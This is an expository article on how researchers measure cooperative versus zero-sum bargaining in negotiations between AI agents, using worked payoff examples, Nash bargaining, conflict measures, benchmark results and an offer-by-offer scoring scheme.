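# Measuring Cooperative and Zero-Sum Dynamics in AI Negotiation and Dialogue

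## Negotiation, payoffs and why the final deal is not enough

In a negotiation, two or more parties whose interests partly conflict and partly overlap exchange proposals and arguments to find out whether they can reach a deal that each prefers to no deal. Psychologists and political scientists have studied negotiation between people for about sixty years, and software now negotiates too. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a small market in which agents built on the company's Claude models haggled over books on behalf of its employees. When Anthropic re-ran the market dozens of times, the choice of model changed the outcomes more than the instructions did.

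Anyone who uses an AI agent to negotiate has reason to ask whether it looks for deals that serve both sides or treats the negotiation as zero-sum, counting the other side's gains as its own losses. Most evaluations measure only how the conversation ended, which is a poor guide to how the agent bargained.

### Issues, payoffs and walk-away values

Researchers make a negotiation measurable by fixing in advance what every possible deal is worth to each party. They list the issues the parties must settle and give each party a private table of payoffs, which are numbers for how much each option is worth to that party. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky et al., 2024) explains the possible patterns with a pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, the number of slices is a distributive issue, because each slice for Alice is one less for Bob. If both like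 cheese, the amount of cheese is a compatible issue, because they want the same thing. A game is integrative if both parties can gain by trading one issue for another. For example, if Alice is much hungrier than Bob, while Bob loves a thick crust and Alice only slightly prefers a thin one, both benefit when Bob gives up slices in exchange for a thick crust.

The tables also need a walk-away value, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. Davidson and colleagues set it to zero, but it can be any number, and it affects what a sensible agent should do. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues usually set it at the lowest score a party would accept, but they also gave a saboteur a walk-away value higher than its score from any possible deal. A party's gain is its payoff above its walk-away value, and the joint gain is the sum of the parties' gains.

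### An example with fixed numbers

Take two AI agents, A and B, that must settle price and delivery. Let x be the share of the price issue that goes A's way and y the share of the delivery issue, each from 0 to 1. Their payoffs are:

A: 30x + 70y

B: 70(1 − x) + 30(1 − y)

If the agents reach no deal, both get 0. Delivery matters more to A and price matters more to B, but neither has seen the other's table. An even split of both issues gives them 50 each. If B gets all of price and A gets all of delivery (x = 0, y = 1), they get 70 each.

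Adding the two formulas gives the joint gain, 100 − 40x + 40y, which grows as A gets more of delivery and shrinks as A gets more of price. It ranges from 60, where each agent wins the issue it cares less about and gets 30, to 140, where each gets 70.

The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one party without making the other worse off. Here it consists of two straight lines that meet where each agent's payoff is 70. Along one line, B holds all of the price and the agents divide delivery, up to the point where B has everything and the payoffs are 0 for A and 100 for B. Along the other, A holds all of delivery and they divide the price, up to 100 for A and 0 for B. The even split lies inside the frontier, about 26 points from it in a straight line.

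A deal that gives one agent 100 and the other 0 is also on the frontier, so efficiency alone does not identify a reasonable bargain. Nash (1950) proposed a rule that does in *The Bargaining Problem*. If each side's payoff without a deal is set to zero, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product of the two payoffs. In the example, that product is 70 × 70 = 4,900, compared with 2,500 for the even split and 0 when one agent takes everything. Nash derived the rule from conditions he thought rational bargainers would meet: they do not settle for a deal when another would be better for both; they gain equally in a symmetrical situation; and if they would choose a deal from a set, they would also choose it from any subset that contains it.

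Symmetry and efficiency are the only two of these conditions needed to solve the example. The set of possible payoffs stays the same if A and B swap places, so by symmetry both must gain equally, and the efficient deal that does this gives them 70 each. For sets that are not symmetrical, Nash rescaled the payoffs so that the deal with the largest product became (1, 1), and showed that no available deal then had payoffs adding up to more than 2. He drew a symmetrical square around all the deals, in which (1, 1) had to be the solution, and then removed the parts of the square that did not correspond to real deals.

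Nash could rescale because payoffs of this kind have no natural unit. Multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by ten does not change Bob's preferences. It does change the joint gain, which is the sum of both sides' gains. In Nash's own barter example, the sum and the product of the gains favor different deals. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill values the ball more than Jack does, so leaving it with Bill would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56. A researcher who scores joint gain therefore assumes that a point for A counts the same as a point for B. That assumption is harmless in an invented game with matched payoff tables, but much less so when the points stand for what real people want.

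The standard names for the two kinds of bargaining come from labour relations. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, first published in 1965, Walton and McKersie (1991) called competitive behaviour meant to influence the division of limited resources distributive bargaining, and problem-solving that increases the joint gain integrative bargaining. They worked from transcripts of labour negotiations, according to Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, and also described how parties shape each other's attitudes and how each side bargains internally. Jared Curhan, a negotiation researcher at MIT, tells Walsh that people often wrongly picture negotiation as a seesaw, where one side can rise only if the other sinks. An agent with this view would regard 50 and 50 as the best that two equals can do, and both sides would forgo 20 points.

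Walton and McKersie use "integrative" and "distributive" for kinds of activity, and one conversation can include both. Other researchers use the same words for situations. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts entire collections of dialogues this way, with price haggling under distributive and job interviews under integrative. The type of activity can easily differ from the type of situation. A and B are in an integrative situation whatever they do, and they can behave like pure competitors almost to the end and still reach the best joint deal.

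### Two conversations, one deal

Suppose A and B talk for six turns, a turn being what one party contributes before the other responds.

In the question dialogue, A opens by suggesting an even split and asks which issue matters more to B. B says price and asks A the same question. A says delivery and offers B three quarters of the price in return for three quarters of delivery. B asks whether A could give up the rest of the price in exchange for the rest of delivery. A offers that trade, and B accepts.

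In the threat dialogue, A begins by demanding all of both issues. B demands the same for itself and threatens to end the talks. A repeats its demand and gives B a last chance to agree. B then concedes half of delivery, calls this its final offer and says it will leave if A refuses. If either leaves, both get 0, so each is also threatening to hurt itself. A concedes all of price but still demands all of delivery, adding that it will remember how B behaved, and B accepts.

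| Turn | Party | Question dialogue: payoffs on offer (A, B) | Threat dialogue: payoffs on offer (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50, 50 | 100, 0 |
| 2 | B | no new offer | 0, 100 |
| 3 | A | 60, 60 | 100, 0 |
| 4 | B | no new offer | 35, 85 |
| 5 | A | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| 6 | B | accepts | accepts |

Both conversations end in a deal, with a joint gain of 140, a distance of zero from the Pareto frontier and the largest possible Nash product. They also take the same number of turns.

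Applying the frontier measure to every offer, instead of only the final deal, would be even more misleading. Every offer in the threat dialogue lies on the frontier, including the demands for everything, because no points are wasted when one agent takes everything. The first offer in the question dialogue falls 26 points short of the frontier, so the threats would look like better negotiating.

### What the benchmarks count

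The first benchmarks for negotiating language models, published in 2024, mainly scored outcomes. Davidson and colleagues reported how often models agreed and what payoffs they reached. They also checked whether the models followed instructions and made offers consistent with their private notes. The agreement rate depended on how agreement was defined. When Claude 2 negotiated with itself, the two sides' notes matched in 61% of games, but both sides also used the required phrase to confirm the deal in only 26% of games.

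*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) reports average payoff and win rate, where the winner is the agent that ends with more than the other. The win rate excludes ties, so it would not count either of the dialogues above.

Abdelnabi and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared at the NeurIPS conference the same year, came closest to scoring the course of a negotiation. They set up games with several parties and counted how many ended in an acceptable deal and how many had an acceptable proposal from the lead negotiator at any point. For GPT-4 without instructions to reason step by step, the figures were 25% and 70%. In many of the failed games, the lead negotiator had therefore proposed a workable deal but failed to close on it, which the final result alone would not have shown. The researchers also plotted, turn by turn, how much the lead negotiator's proposals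 were worth to itself and to the group.

Scoring agents by outcome is still common. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) judges agents on agreement rate, number of rounds, and the share of the available surplus they realise before and after accounting for the cost of delay. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports acceptance rates and payoffs, and uses the number of rounds and the volume of trade to measure how the interaction unfolds. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) argues against reducing performance to a single agreement rate, and adds scores for how accurately an agent models its opponent and for deals it makes when it should have walked away. Of these measures, perhaps only the accuracy of the agents' beliefs about each other would distinguish the question dialogue from the threat dialogue.

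### What the ending leaves out

A and B may have to deal with each other again. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated in two rounds and reported how they felt about the first. Those who felt better about it did better in the second round, individually and jointly, even after controlling for the first round's economic results. They were also keener to meet the same counterpart again, which objective performance did not predict. The control matters because profit also affects feelings. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015) found that the profitability of an earlier exchange affected people's emotions, motives and opening positions in the next negotiation. The study by Curhan and colleagues comes close to the comparison between the two dialogues, where the payoffs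 are the same but the experience differs.

The damage can arrive sooner, while the parties carry out the deal. In *Getting to less*, Hart and Schweitzer (2020) found across six studies that people who negotiated their wage could perform worse on the work afterwards than people who received a fixed offer. They traced this to a stronger sense of conflict with the other party. Their experiments compare negotiating with not negotiating, so they do not show that threats do more harm than questions. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper provide more direct evidence on that point, finding that people who faced an angry counterpart were less trusting and more likely to back out of a deal they had accepted.

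All of this evidence comes from people. An AI agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones cannot resent how it was treated in them, so the findings apply most clearly when the counterpart is a person. They apply less certainly when two agents keep records of each other.

Hostile tactics can make talks break down whether or not anyone's feelings are involved. Bianchi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent in a game about dividing 100 dollars. It won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about 49 dollars, roughly what it earned without the instruction, because some of the talks collapsed and paid nothing. The threat dialogue could also have collapsed at turn 5. If one in four such conversations ended in a walkout, the expected joint gain would fall from 140 to 105, barely above the 100 from an even split. The deal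 rate over many runs would reveal the walkouts but not which moves caused them, and a single transcript that ends in a deal would not reveal the risk. Some scoring rules also hide breakdowns. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) excludes negotiations that an agent abandons halfway from that agent's bargaining scores, and therefore lists abandonments separately.

Finally, a developer who wants to improve an agent needs to know what it did well or badly. In the question dialogue, the agents found out what the other side wanted and built the deal from that. In the threat dialogue, neither agent learned what the other wanted. Each gave ground on the issue that mattered least to it, and the two payoff tables happened to be compatible. If the pairs were judged only by their identical scores, they would appear equally skilled. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar gap in current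 models, which respond to what the other side values but do not consistently turn that knowledge into bargaining leverage. It also warns that outcome numbers alone are easy to over-interpret. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that people and language models can reach similar totals with different bargaining styles. Poor results are just as ambiguous. Anthropic attributed the shortfall in its book market mostly to what the agents did not know about the people they represented, rather than to how they traded.

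### Four meanings of a cooperative move

To score the path of a negotiation, researchers must decide which moves are cooperative, and they have at least four methods for doing so. A's offer at turn 5 is 70 and 70 in both dialogues, but its score differs under each method.

One way to judge A's offer is by how it changes the payoffs from A's previous offer. In the question dialogue each side gains 10 points, while in the threat dialogue A loses 30 and B gains 70. Another way is by motive, meaning whether A wanted a deal that was good for B or only feared that B would leave, but we can't infer this from the payoffs. Wording is easier to observe, and by that measure the threat dialogue does badly because A makes its offer resentfully. The last option is expected effect, meaning how much the turn changes the outcome the parties were heading for. In the question dialogue, agreement is already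 close when A makes its offer, so the offer changes little. In the threat dialogue, B is about to walk out, so the same offer, though resentful, may increase the joint gain more than any other turn in either conversation.

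## How much conflict the situation itself contains

Before applying any of these methods, a researcher has to know how much conflict the payoffs contain, because the same move can help both sides in one situation and only shift points in another. Suppose A refuses to give up any delivery. In the running example this can serve both agents, as long as A is flexible on price, since the best joint deal gives A all of delivery. Now suppose that both agents care equally about both issues:

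A: 50x + 50y

B: 50(1 − x) + 50(1 − y)

In this equal-weights version, every deal is worth 100 points in total. A's refusal can't increase that total, so any points A gains by refusing come from B's share.

Outcome scores depend on the situation in the same way. With equal weights, any deal earns 100% of the possible joint gain, even if the agents reach it through threats. In the running example, a random deal earns an average of 100 out of a possible 140 points, or 71%, so an agent that scores 71% has done no better than chance.

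According to *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*, bargaining positions largely determine how negotiators behave, yet negotiators mostly attribute the other side's behaviour to personality traits such as cooperativeness or agreeableness, partly because they know too little about the other side's situation. Anyone who labels a transcript without seeing the payoff tables has the same problem. Davidson and colleagues guarded against a related mistake, which is to credit a model with skill when it merely had the easier role. They had each model play both roles and both starting positions, then averaged the results.

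### A fixed sum is not quite zero-sum

Many tests of language models use haggling over a price. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes such tests as effectively zero-sum and instead uses a job contract with several issues. But even two parties haggling over a single price share an interest in avoiding an outcome where both get nothing. In the equal-weights version of the contract, any deal is worth 100 points in total and failing to agree is worth 0, so the negotiation is zero-sum only in the choice among deals.

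In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a fixed amount, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about its own payoff would accept any positive offer, while one who cared only about not falling behind would reject anything below half. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a BFI research brief from the University of Chicago by Araujo and Uhlig, describes several ways language models play the game. In the "human" mode, a model rejects low offers, much as people do. In the "altruistic" mode, it gives away considerably more than half. Rejection hurts both players, so even in this game a hostile move can destroy value as well as redistribute it.

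### Three measures of conflict

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) sets the level of conflict in its experiments with a compatibility ratio, M/C, where M is the best joint payoff available and C is the sum of what each party would get from its own favourite deal. In the paper's running example, each agent's favourite deal is worth 100 to it and the best joint payoff is 140, so the ratio is 140/200 = 0.7. With equal weights, the best joint payoff is 100 and the ratio is 100/200 = 0.5. For two parties with no negative payoffs, the ratio can't fall below 0.5, because they could always choose the favourite deal of whichever party gains more. A ratio of 1 means some deal gives both parties the most they could get.

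A second measure is the correlation between the two parties' payoffs, which shows how far deals that are better for A tend to be worse for B. If x and y vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and v is the variance of each, then:

covariance of the payoffs = −(30 × 70 + 70 × 30)v = −4,200v

variance of each payoff = (30² + 70²)v = 5,800v

correlation = −4,200/5,800 ≈ −0.72

With equal weights the correlation is exactly −1.

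The result depends on which outcomes the researcher counts. Most of the deals in that calculation are wasteful ones that competent negotiators would avoid. If we count only deals on the Pareto frontier, spread evenly along it, the correlation in the running example is about −0.92, so the same payoffs look more opposed. Counting breakdowns raises the correlation. If one negotiation in four ends without a deal, the correlation in the equal-weights version rises from −1 to +0.2, because both agents do badly when they fail to agree.

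Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, divide the players' payoffs in each outcome, A and B, into a shared part, (A + B)/2, which both players receive, and an opposed part, (A − B)/2, which the first player gains and the second loses. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that every two-player game splits uniquely into a team game and a zero-sum game in this way.

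| Measure | Running example | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility ratio | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Correlation over evenly spread deals | −0.72 | −1 |
| Shared part of a deal | 50 − 20x + 20y (from 30 to 70) | always 50 |
| Opposed part of a deal | 50x + 50y − 50 (from −50 to 50) | 50x + 50y − 50 (from −50 to 50) |

The opposed part is the same in the running example as it is with equal weights, so A and B have just as much to fight over. But in the running example they also have a shared interest in choosing the right deal. With equal weights, their only shared interest is in reaching some deal, because any deal raises the shared part from 0 to 50.

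The split also explains the correlation. In the running example, the shared part accounts for about 14% of the variation in payoffs across deals and the opposed part for 86%. Because the two agents' payoffs vary equally, the correlation is the first share minus the second, or about −0.72.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to propose a settlement. The players choose the actions that maximize the shared part, and then the strategically weaker player compensates the stronger one. In their smallest example, one player can decline to act, leaving both with nothing, or sacrifice $1 so that the other gains $3. The shared part of the sacrifice is $1 each. The first player can prevent the second from gaining any advantage by declining, so the settlement has the second player pay back $2, leaving each with $1. In the running example, either agent can hold the opposed part at 0 by refusing every deal,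 so this method gives each agent 70, as Nash's does.

### Whether a point is worth the same to both sides

The compatibility ratio and the split both add A's points to B's, so rescaling A's payoffs changes both measures.

| Scale of A's payoffs | Ratio in the running example | Ratio with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Doubled | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Multiplied by ten | 0.91 | 0.91 |

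When A's points are multiplied by ten, the ratio no longer distinguishes a situation with useful trades from one without any. The best joint deal in the running example also changes, and A now takes everything because its points are so much larger than B's. The split is distorted too. With equal weights, the shared part changes from a constant 50 to 50 + 225x + 225y, as if both agents wanted A to win. The correlation remains −0.72 in the running example and −1 with equal weights.

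One remedy is to put both parties on a common scale. Yao and colleagues build every scenario so that the two agents' individual maximums are equal. This makes the ratio well defined, but it assumes that getting their favourite deal matters equally to both sides. That is doubtful when a landlord with fifty flats negotiates with a tenant who will be homeless without one.

Money is another possible scale. Kalai and Kalai restrict their theory to games with side payments, in which each player values outcomes in dollars and can compensate the other. That assumption may be close enough to true for two companies. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business-school exercises, reports the joint gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Measuring each party's gains from its walk-away value gives the two parties' scales the same zero point, but it doesn't make their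 units equal.

A researcher who can't defend any common scale can still use the correlation, check whether a deal lies on the Pareto frontier, and identify the deal with the largest Nash product, because none of these measures requires a common scale. The size of a joint gain, however, is undefined without one.

### Conflict between payoffs and conflict between players

A measure of the payoffs also doesn't show how the players will treat each other. In *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, an open problem posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021, Turner asked for a number that ranges from games where the payoffs always add up to the same amount to games where both players always receive the same payoff. One reader suggested correlation, and another argued that the payoff table already determines how aligned the players are.

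A reply to that argument used the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both are hunting the stag, a partner who switches to the hare makes both hunters worse off. A partner who stays with the stag seems more aligned, although the payoff table is the same in both cases.

Turner thought an answer from Vanessa Kosoy solved the problem. Kosoy's measure holds A's choice fixed and places B's action on a scale from the worst thing B could have done for A (0) to the best (1). If B alone could pick the deal in the running example, A's payoff could be anything from 0 to 100, so a deal worth 70 to A would score 0.7. Even in a zero-sum game, B could score 1 by giving A everything.

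The measure is asymmetric, since A may treat B worse than B treats A. It also doesn't include how much the action lowers B's own payoff, so it can't be used to distinguish generosity from indifference. In the running example, B can raise A's payoff by 70 points by giving up delivery, which lowers B's own payoff by only 30.

Another answer compared the expected sum of payoffs with the best and worst sums possible. One contributor noted that comparing a sum of payoffs with the largest individual payoff gives different results on different scales. The compatibility ratio has the same weakness.

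### What happens when researchers vary the conflict

Yao and colleagues tested how language models negotiate at three levels of conflict. Two agents buy from a common pool of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each has its own budget and three private projects, and each project turns a particular mix of resources into points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined request for any resource exceeds the pool's supply, both get nothing for that round. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own total reward over four rounds.

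The researchers generated scenarios with compatibility ratios close to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so the running example falls between the two harder levels. They kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone on its first attempt when it saw both sides' projects. They also varied whether an agent kept the same partner and whether the projects changed between rounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played against themselves and each other in 720 games, totaling 2,880 rounds.

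The first three results columns below are averages over all six pairings. The last two cover only models playing against themselves, because Yao and colleagues ran the version without talk only that way.

| Compatibility ratio | Rounds lost to excess demand | Share of best joint reward | Rounds at the joint optimum | Share of best joint reward, same model, with talk | Same model, without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
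| 0.5 | 25% | 68% | 31% | 63% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 78% | 55% | 75% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 89% | 71% | 87% | 57% |

The same agents look much less cooperative at 0.5 than at 1.0, so differences between two models tested at different levels would mostly reflect the scenarios. Results also depend on the partner. At 0.5, two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68% of the best joint reward and two copies of Sonnet earned 64%, but GPT-5 mini paired with Sonnet earned 80%. The mixed pair did better mainly by avoiding excess demand, and it reached the joint optimum slightly less often than two copies of GPT-5 mini.

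Talking helped at every level of conflict, including when the agents' goals were fully compatible, because several plans may suit both agents and they lose the round if they follow different ones. Yao and colleagues calculate that the agents need at least three messages to settle on a plan: one agent describes its projects, the other proposes an allocation, and the first checks it.

### Misunderstanding that looks like competition

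The results at 1.0 are the best evidence that agents can reach poor joint outcomes without competing. The agents missed the joint optimum in 29% of rounds, even though both could have had their individual maximum in the same round and neither had anything to gain by missing it.

Yao and colleagues describe four ways in which the agents went wrong:

- **Lost history.** When one agent's memory was reset each round, pairs of Qwen reached the joint optimum less often by 7.7 percentage points, and pairs of GPT-5 mini by 6.3. Sonnet did slightly better after resets, perhaps because it used more of the available messages.
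- **Anchoring.** Agents stuck to early plans. After rounds that succeeded but fell short of the optimum, they repeated exactly the same purchases 29% of the time.
- **Equal splits.** Agents requested identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds were suboptimal. An even split sounds fair, but it ignores the differences between the projects.
- **Lost commitments.** Agents agreed on quantities and then bought something else.

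To find out how much of this came from missing information, the researchers ran 120 games with Qwen and GPT-5 mini in which both agents saw all the project details before they talked. The share of rounds lost to excess demand fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, the share with suboptimal equal splits fell from 5% to 1.7%, and the agents earned 85% of the best joint reward, up from 80%. But they reached the joint optimum no more often than before (50% of rounds, compared with 53%), and anchoring doubled. They now agreed on a plan early and stopped looking for a better one.

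Yao and colleagues say they chose this pair because it was the weakest mixed pair under high conflict, which would make the test conservative. But in their results, Qwen and Sonnet did worse, reaching 64% of the best joint reward compared with 74% for the chosen pair. Full information might have helped Qwen and Sonnet more, since they had more room to improve.

The researchers also had language models label every round. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned five of the eight labels and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the other three. The researchers compared the models' labels with human labels on 40 rounds. The last column below gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

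| Label | All rounds | Rounds lost to excess demand | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible beliefs about the task or partner | 21% | 39% | 0.53 |
| Breaking a public commitment | 17% | 42% | 0.63 |
| Withdrawing from bargaining or clarification | 33% | 33% | 0.70 |
| Dividing up resources or projects | 26% | 2% | 0.53 |
| Repairing a misunderstanding | 24% | 1% | 0.30 |
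| Volunteering project details | 56% | 57% | 0.45 |
| Appealing to fairness | 17% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Threatening | 2% | 4% | 0.79 |

The check covered only forty rounds. The human labellers found threats in two of them, so the high kappa for threats depends on very few cases. Yao and colleagues treat the labels as exploratory and base their main results on the purchases.

Threats were rare even in failed rounds, while confusion and broken commitments were common. This fits the researchers' view that the agents mainly failed to build a shared understanding or to keep it until they had to act. Someone who scored the agents only on their purchases might have called them greedy.

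A broken commitment can also be deliberate. In some transcripts, an agent worked out a new plan without referring to its own earlier proposal, which looks like forgetting. In others, it dropped an agreed plan once it noticed a more rewarding option. Showing the agents each other's projects cut the incompatible beliefs from 37.5% of rounds to 1%, but barely changed the rate of broken commitments. Yao and colleagues leave separating misunderstanding from rational defection to future work.

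At higher levels of conflict, self-interest is a more plausible explanation, since the joint optimum may require one agent to accept much less than the other. The agents could have compensated by taking turns getting the higher reward, but when the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed in only 16% of consecutive rounds.

### The conflict that negotiators imagine

Negotiators can also be wrong about how much conflict there is. Suppose A assumes that B has the same priorities as A, valuing price at 30 and delivery at 70. A would then conclude that every deal is worth 100 points in total, that the compatibility ratio is 0.5 and that the correlation is −1. The true figures are 0.7 and −0.72. Negotiation researchers call this mistake the fixed-pie belief.

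*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of people in which most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. The researchers distinguished two errors. Negotiators make the fixed-sum error when they miss that the parties have different priorities and could trade, and the incompatibility error when they miss that both sides want the same thing on an issue. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so a test for one can't replace a test for the other.

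Researchers measure the belief by asking negotiators about the other side's payoffs and comparing their answers with the real table. If A estimated that delivery was worth 70 points to B, it would be wrong by 40. Thompson and Hastie also used what people said while thinking aloud. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, also from 1990, they identified six ways in which the perceptions of biased and accurate negotiators differed after five minutes. They concluded that the key is whether people can disprove their mistaken belief early.

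Looking at the final deal can't replace asking such questions. Negotiation's *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), a newsletter article, describes an exercise in which both sides wanted the same result on two issues. Yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that result for at least one of the two. Even those who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side. Outsiders may see compatible interests more clearly. In an experiment reported in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice them.

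Zero-sum belief doesn't always lead to a bad deal. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world is positive-sum?* (2026) describes the idea that such thinking is harmful as a received view, and asks whether people who always follow a zero-sum decision rule do worse. In the threat dialogue, both agents bargain as if every point were contested, and each still gets 70.

Researchers have also disagreed about how the belief harms negotiators, when it does. *"Fixed pie" a la mode* (1995) contrasts negotiators who reason well from poor information with those who have good information and misuse it. Language models seem to have both problems. Equal splits became rarer once Yao and colleagues revealed the agents' projects, which suggests that the agents had lacked information. The agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* had the information but didn't reliably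 exploit it.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) tests language models for the incompatibility error. Pairs of agents held 160 negotiations that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same result. The agents reached a deal 96% of the time, in about six turns on average, but 77% of the deals missed that result. The paper interprets this as the same bias that people show, in agents with no competitive emotions to overcome.

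The paper's baseline allows a simpler explanation. Agents picking at random among the packages acceptable to both sides would have missed the shared preference about 75% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from how often the actual agents missed it. An agent that never asked what the other side wanted would do about as badly as one that believed the other side wanted the opposite.

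## Scoring offers by what each side gains or loses

A researcher who has both sides' payoff tables can score a negotiation offer by offer. The usual method is to compare each offer with the same party's previous one and calculate how the change would affect both sides if the other side accepted. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov first published this method in 2007 and developed it in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies* (2011).

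The change between two successive offers by the same party is a step. Let ΔS be the change in that party's own payoff and ΔO the change in the other side's. Every step then belongs to exactly one of six classes:

| Class | Own payoff | Other side's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | ΔS > 0 | ΔO > 0 |
| Selfish | ΔS > 0 | ΔO ≤ 0 |
| Concession | ΔS < 0 | ΔO ≥ 0 |
| Unfortunate | ΔS ≤ 0 | ΔO < 0 |
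| Nice | ΔS = 0 | ΔO > 0 |
| Silent | ΔS = 0 | ΔO = 0 |

Bosse and Jonker had earlier defined the fortunate, selfish, concession and unfortunate classes. Hindriks and colleagues added nice steps because, in some strategies, a negotiator looks for offers that are better for the other side and no worse for itself before conceding anything. They added silent steps because negotiators sometimes repeat an offer. Few real steps leave a payoff exactly unchanged, so Hindriks and colleagues allow a small tolerance. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, for example, a step that lowers its maker's payoff by 0.005 can still count as nice.

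The classes use both payoffs because giving something up doesn't guarantee that the other side gains. Raiffa described talks between New York City and a police officers' association. The two sides disagreed on almost everything, but both wanted to fire the police commissioner, so a negotiator who "conceded" on that issue would have made both sides worse off. In Bosse and Jonker's experiments, people and a software agent designed to concede both made mostly concessions, though people's steps were more varied. Both also made unfortunate steps like the one in Raiffa's example, but people made fewer.

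The word "unfortunate" suggests an accident, but the class also includes steps that hurt the other side without any loss to the party making them, and those steps could be spiteful.

### Shared and opposed change

Suppose A has offered the even split, worth 50 to each agent, and now makes a new offer. If A asks for all of delivery and half of the price, A gains 35 and B loses 15. If A asks for all of the price and half of delivery, A gains 15 and B loses 35. Both steps are selfish, but asking for delivery raises the total from 100 to 120, while asking for the price cuts it to 80.

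Concessions have the same problem. The total rises to 120 if A gives B all of the price, but falls to 80 if A gives B all of delivery. A researcher who counted every concession as cooperative and every selfish step as uncooperative would sometimes reward moves that lower the total and penalise moves that raise it.

The split that Kalai and Kalai apply to whole games also works for a single step:

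shared change = (ΔS + ΔO)/2

opposed change = (ΔS − ΔO)/2

| A's new offer, after the even split | Class | Change for A, B | Shared change | Opposed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of delivery, none of the price | Fortunate | +20, +20 | +20 | 0 |
| All of delivery, half of the price | Selfish | +35, −15 | +10 | +25 |
| Half of delivery, all of the price | Selfish | +15, −35 | −10 | +25 |
| Half of delivery, none of the price | Concession | −15, +35 | +10 | −25 |
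| None of delivery, half of the price | Concession | −35, +15 | −10 | −25 |
| Five sevenths of delivery, none of the price | Nice | 0, +28.6 | +14.3 | −14.3 |
| None of delivery, all of the price | Unfortunate | −20, −20 | −20 | 0 |

A step's class depends on whether the shared change or the opposed change is larger. If the shared change is larger, both payoffs move in the same direction and the step is fortunate or unfortunate. If the opposed change is larger, the step is selfish or a concession, and its class doesn't show whether the total rose or fell. Reporting the shared change separately shows this.

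But the shared change can be calculated meaningfully only if both sides' points are on a common scale. The classes don't require one, because they depend only on whether each payoff rises or falls. If we multiplied A's payoffs by 2.5, A would gain 37.5 points by asking for all of the price, and B would lose 35. The step would still be classed as selfish, but it would appear to increase the joint gain.

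Which classes of step are possible also depends on the situation. In the equal-weights version, whatever one agent gains the other loses, so no step can be fortunate, nice or unfortunate. The best step in the running example, trading half of the price for half of delivery, would be silent in this version. An agent that makes no fortunate steps may therefore have had none available.

### When a selfish step is a defection

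Turner's *What counts as defection?* (2020) offers a definition that distinguishes between A's two selfish steps. A player defects by raising its own payoff while lowering the group's total, which can give some players more weight than others. Turner compares a player's action with a baseline set of strategies and holds the other players' strategies fixed. To apply this to offers, we can use A's previous offer as the baseline and assume that B would accept either one. With equal weights, a step is then a defection if:

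ΔS > 0 and ΔS + ΔO < 0

By this definition, asking for all of the price is a defection, but asking for all of delivery isn't. The wasteful concession isn't a defection either, because A gains nothing from it. The definition therefore covers only offers that destroy value while benefiting the side that makes them.

Turner proves that with equal weights, nobody can defect in a game where the payoffs always add up to the same amount, or in one where all players receive the same payoff. In the equal-weights version of the contract, A could therefore demand everything without defecting. This makes equal weights suitable for detecting lost value, but not for detecting unfair demands.

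The choice of baseline also matters. A opens the threat dialogue by demanding both issues, for payoffs of 100 and 0. This is a defection relative to the best joint deal, because it raises A's payoff by 30 and cuts the total from 140 to 100, but not relative to the even split, which has the same total. Turner acknowledges that the baseline is a free parameter. The weights are free parameters too. If B's points counted for less than three sevenths as much as A's, asking for all of the price would no longer be a defection.

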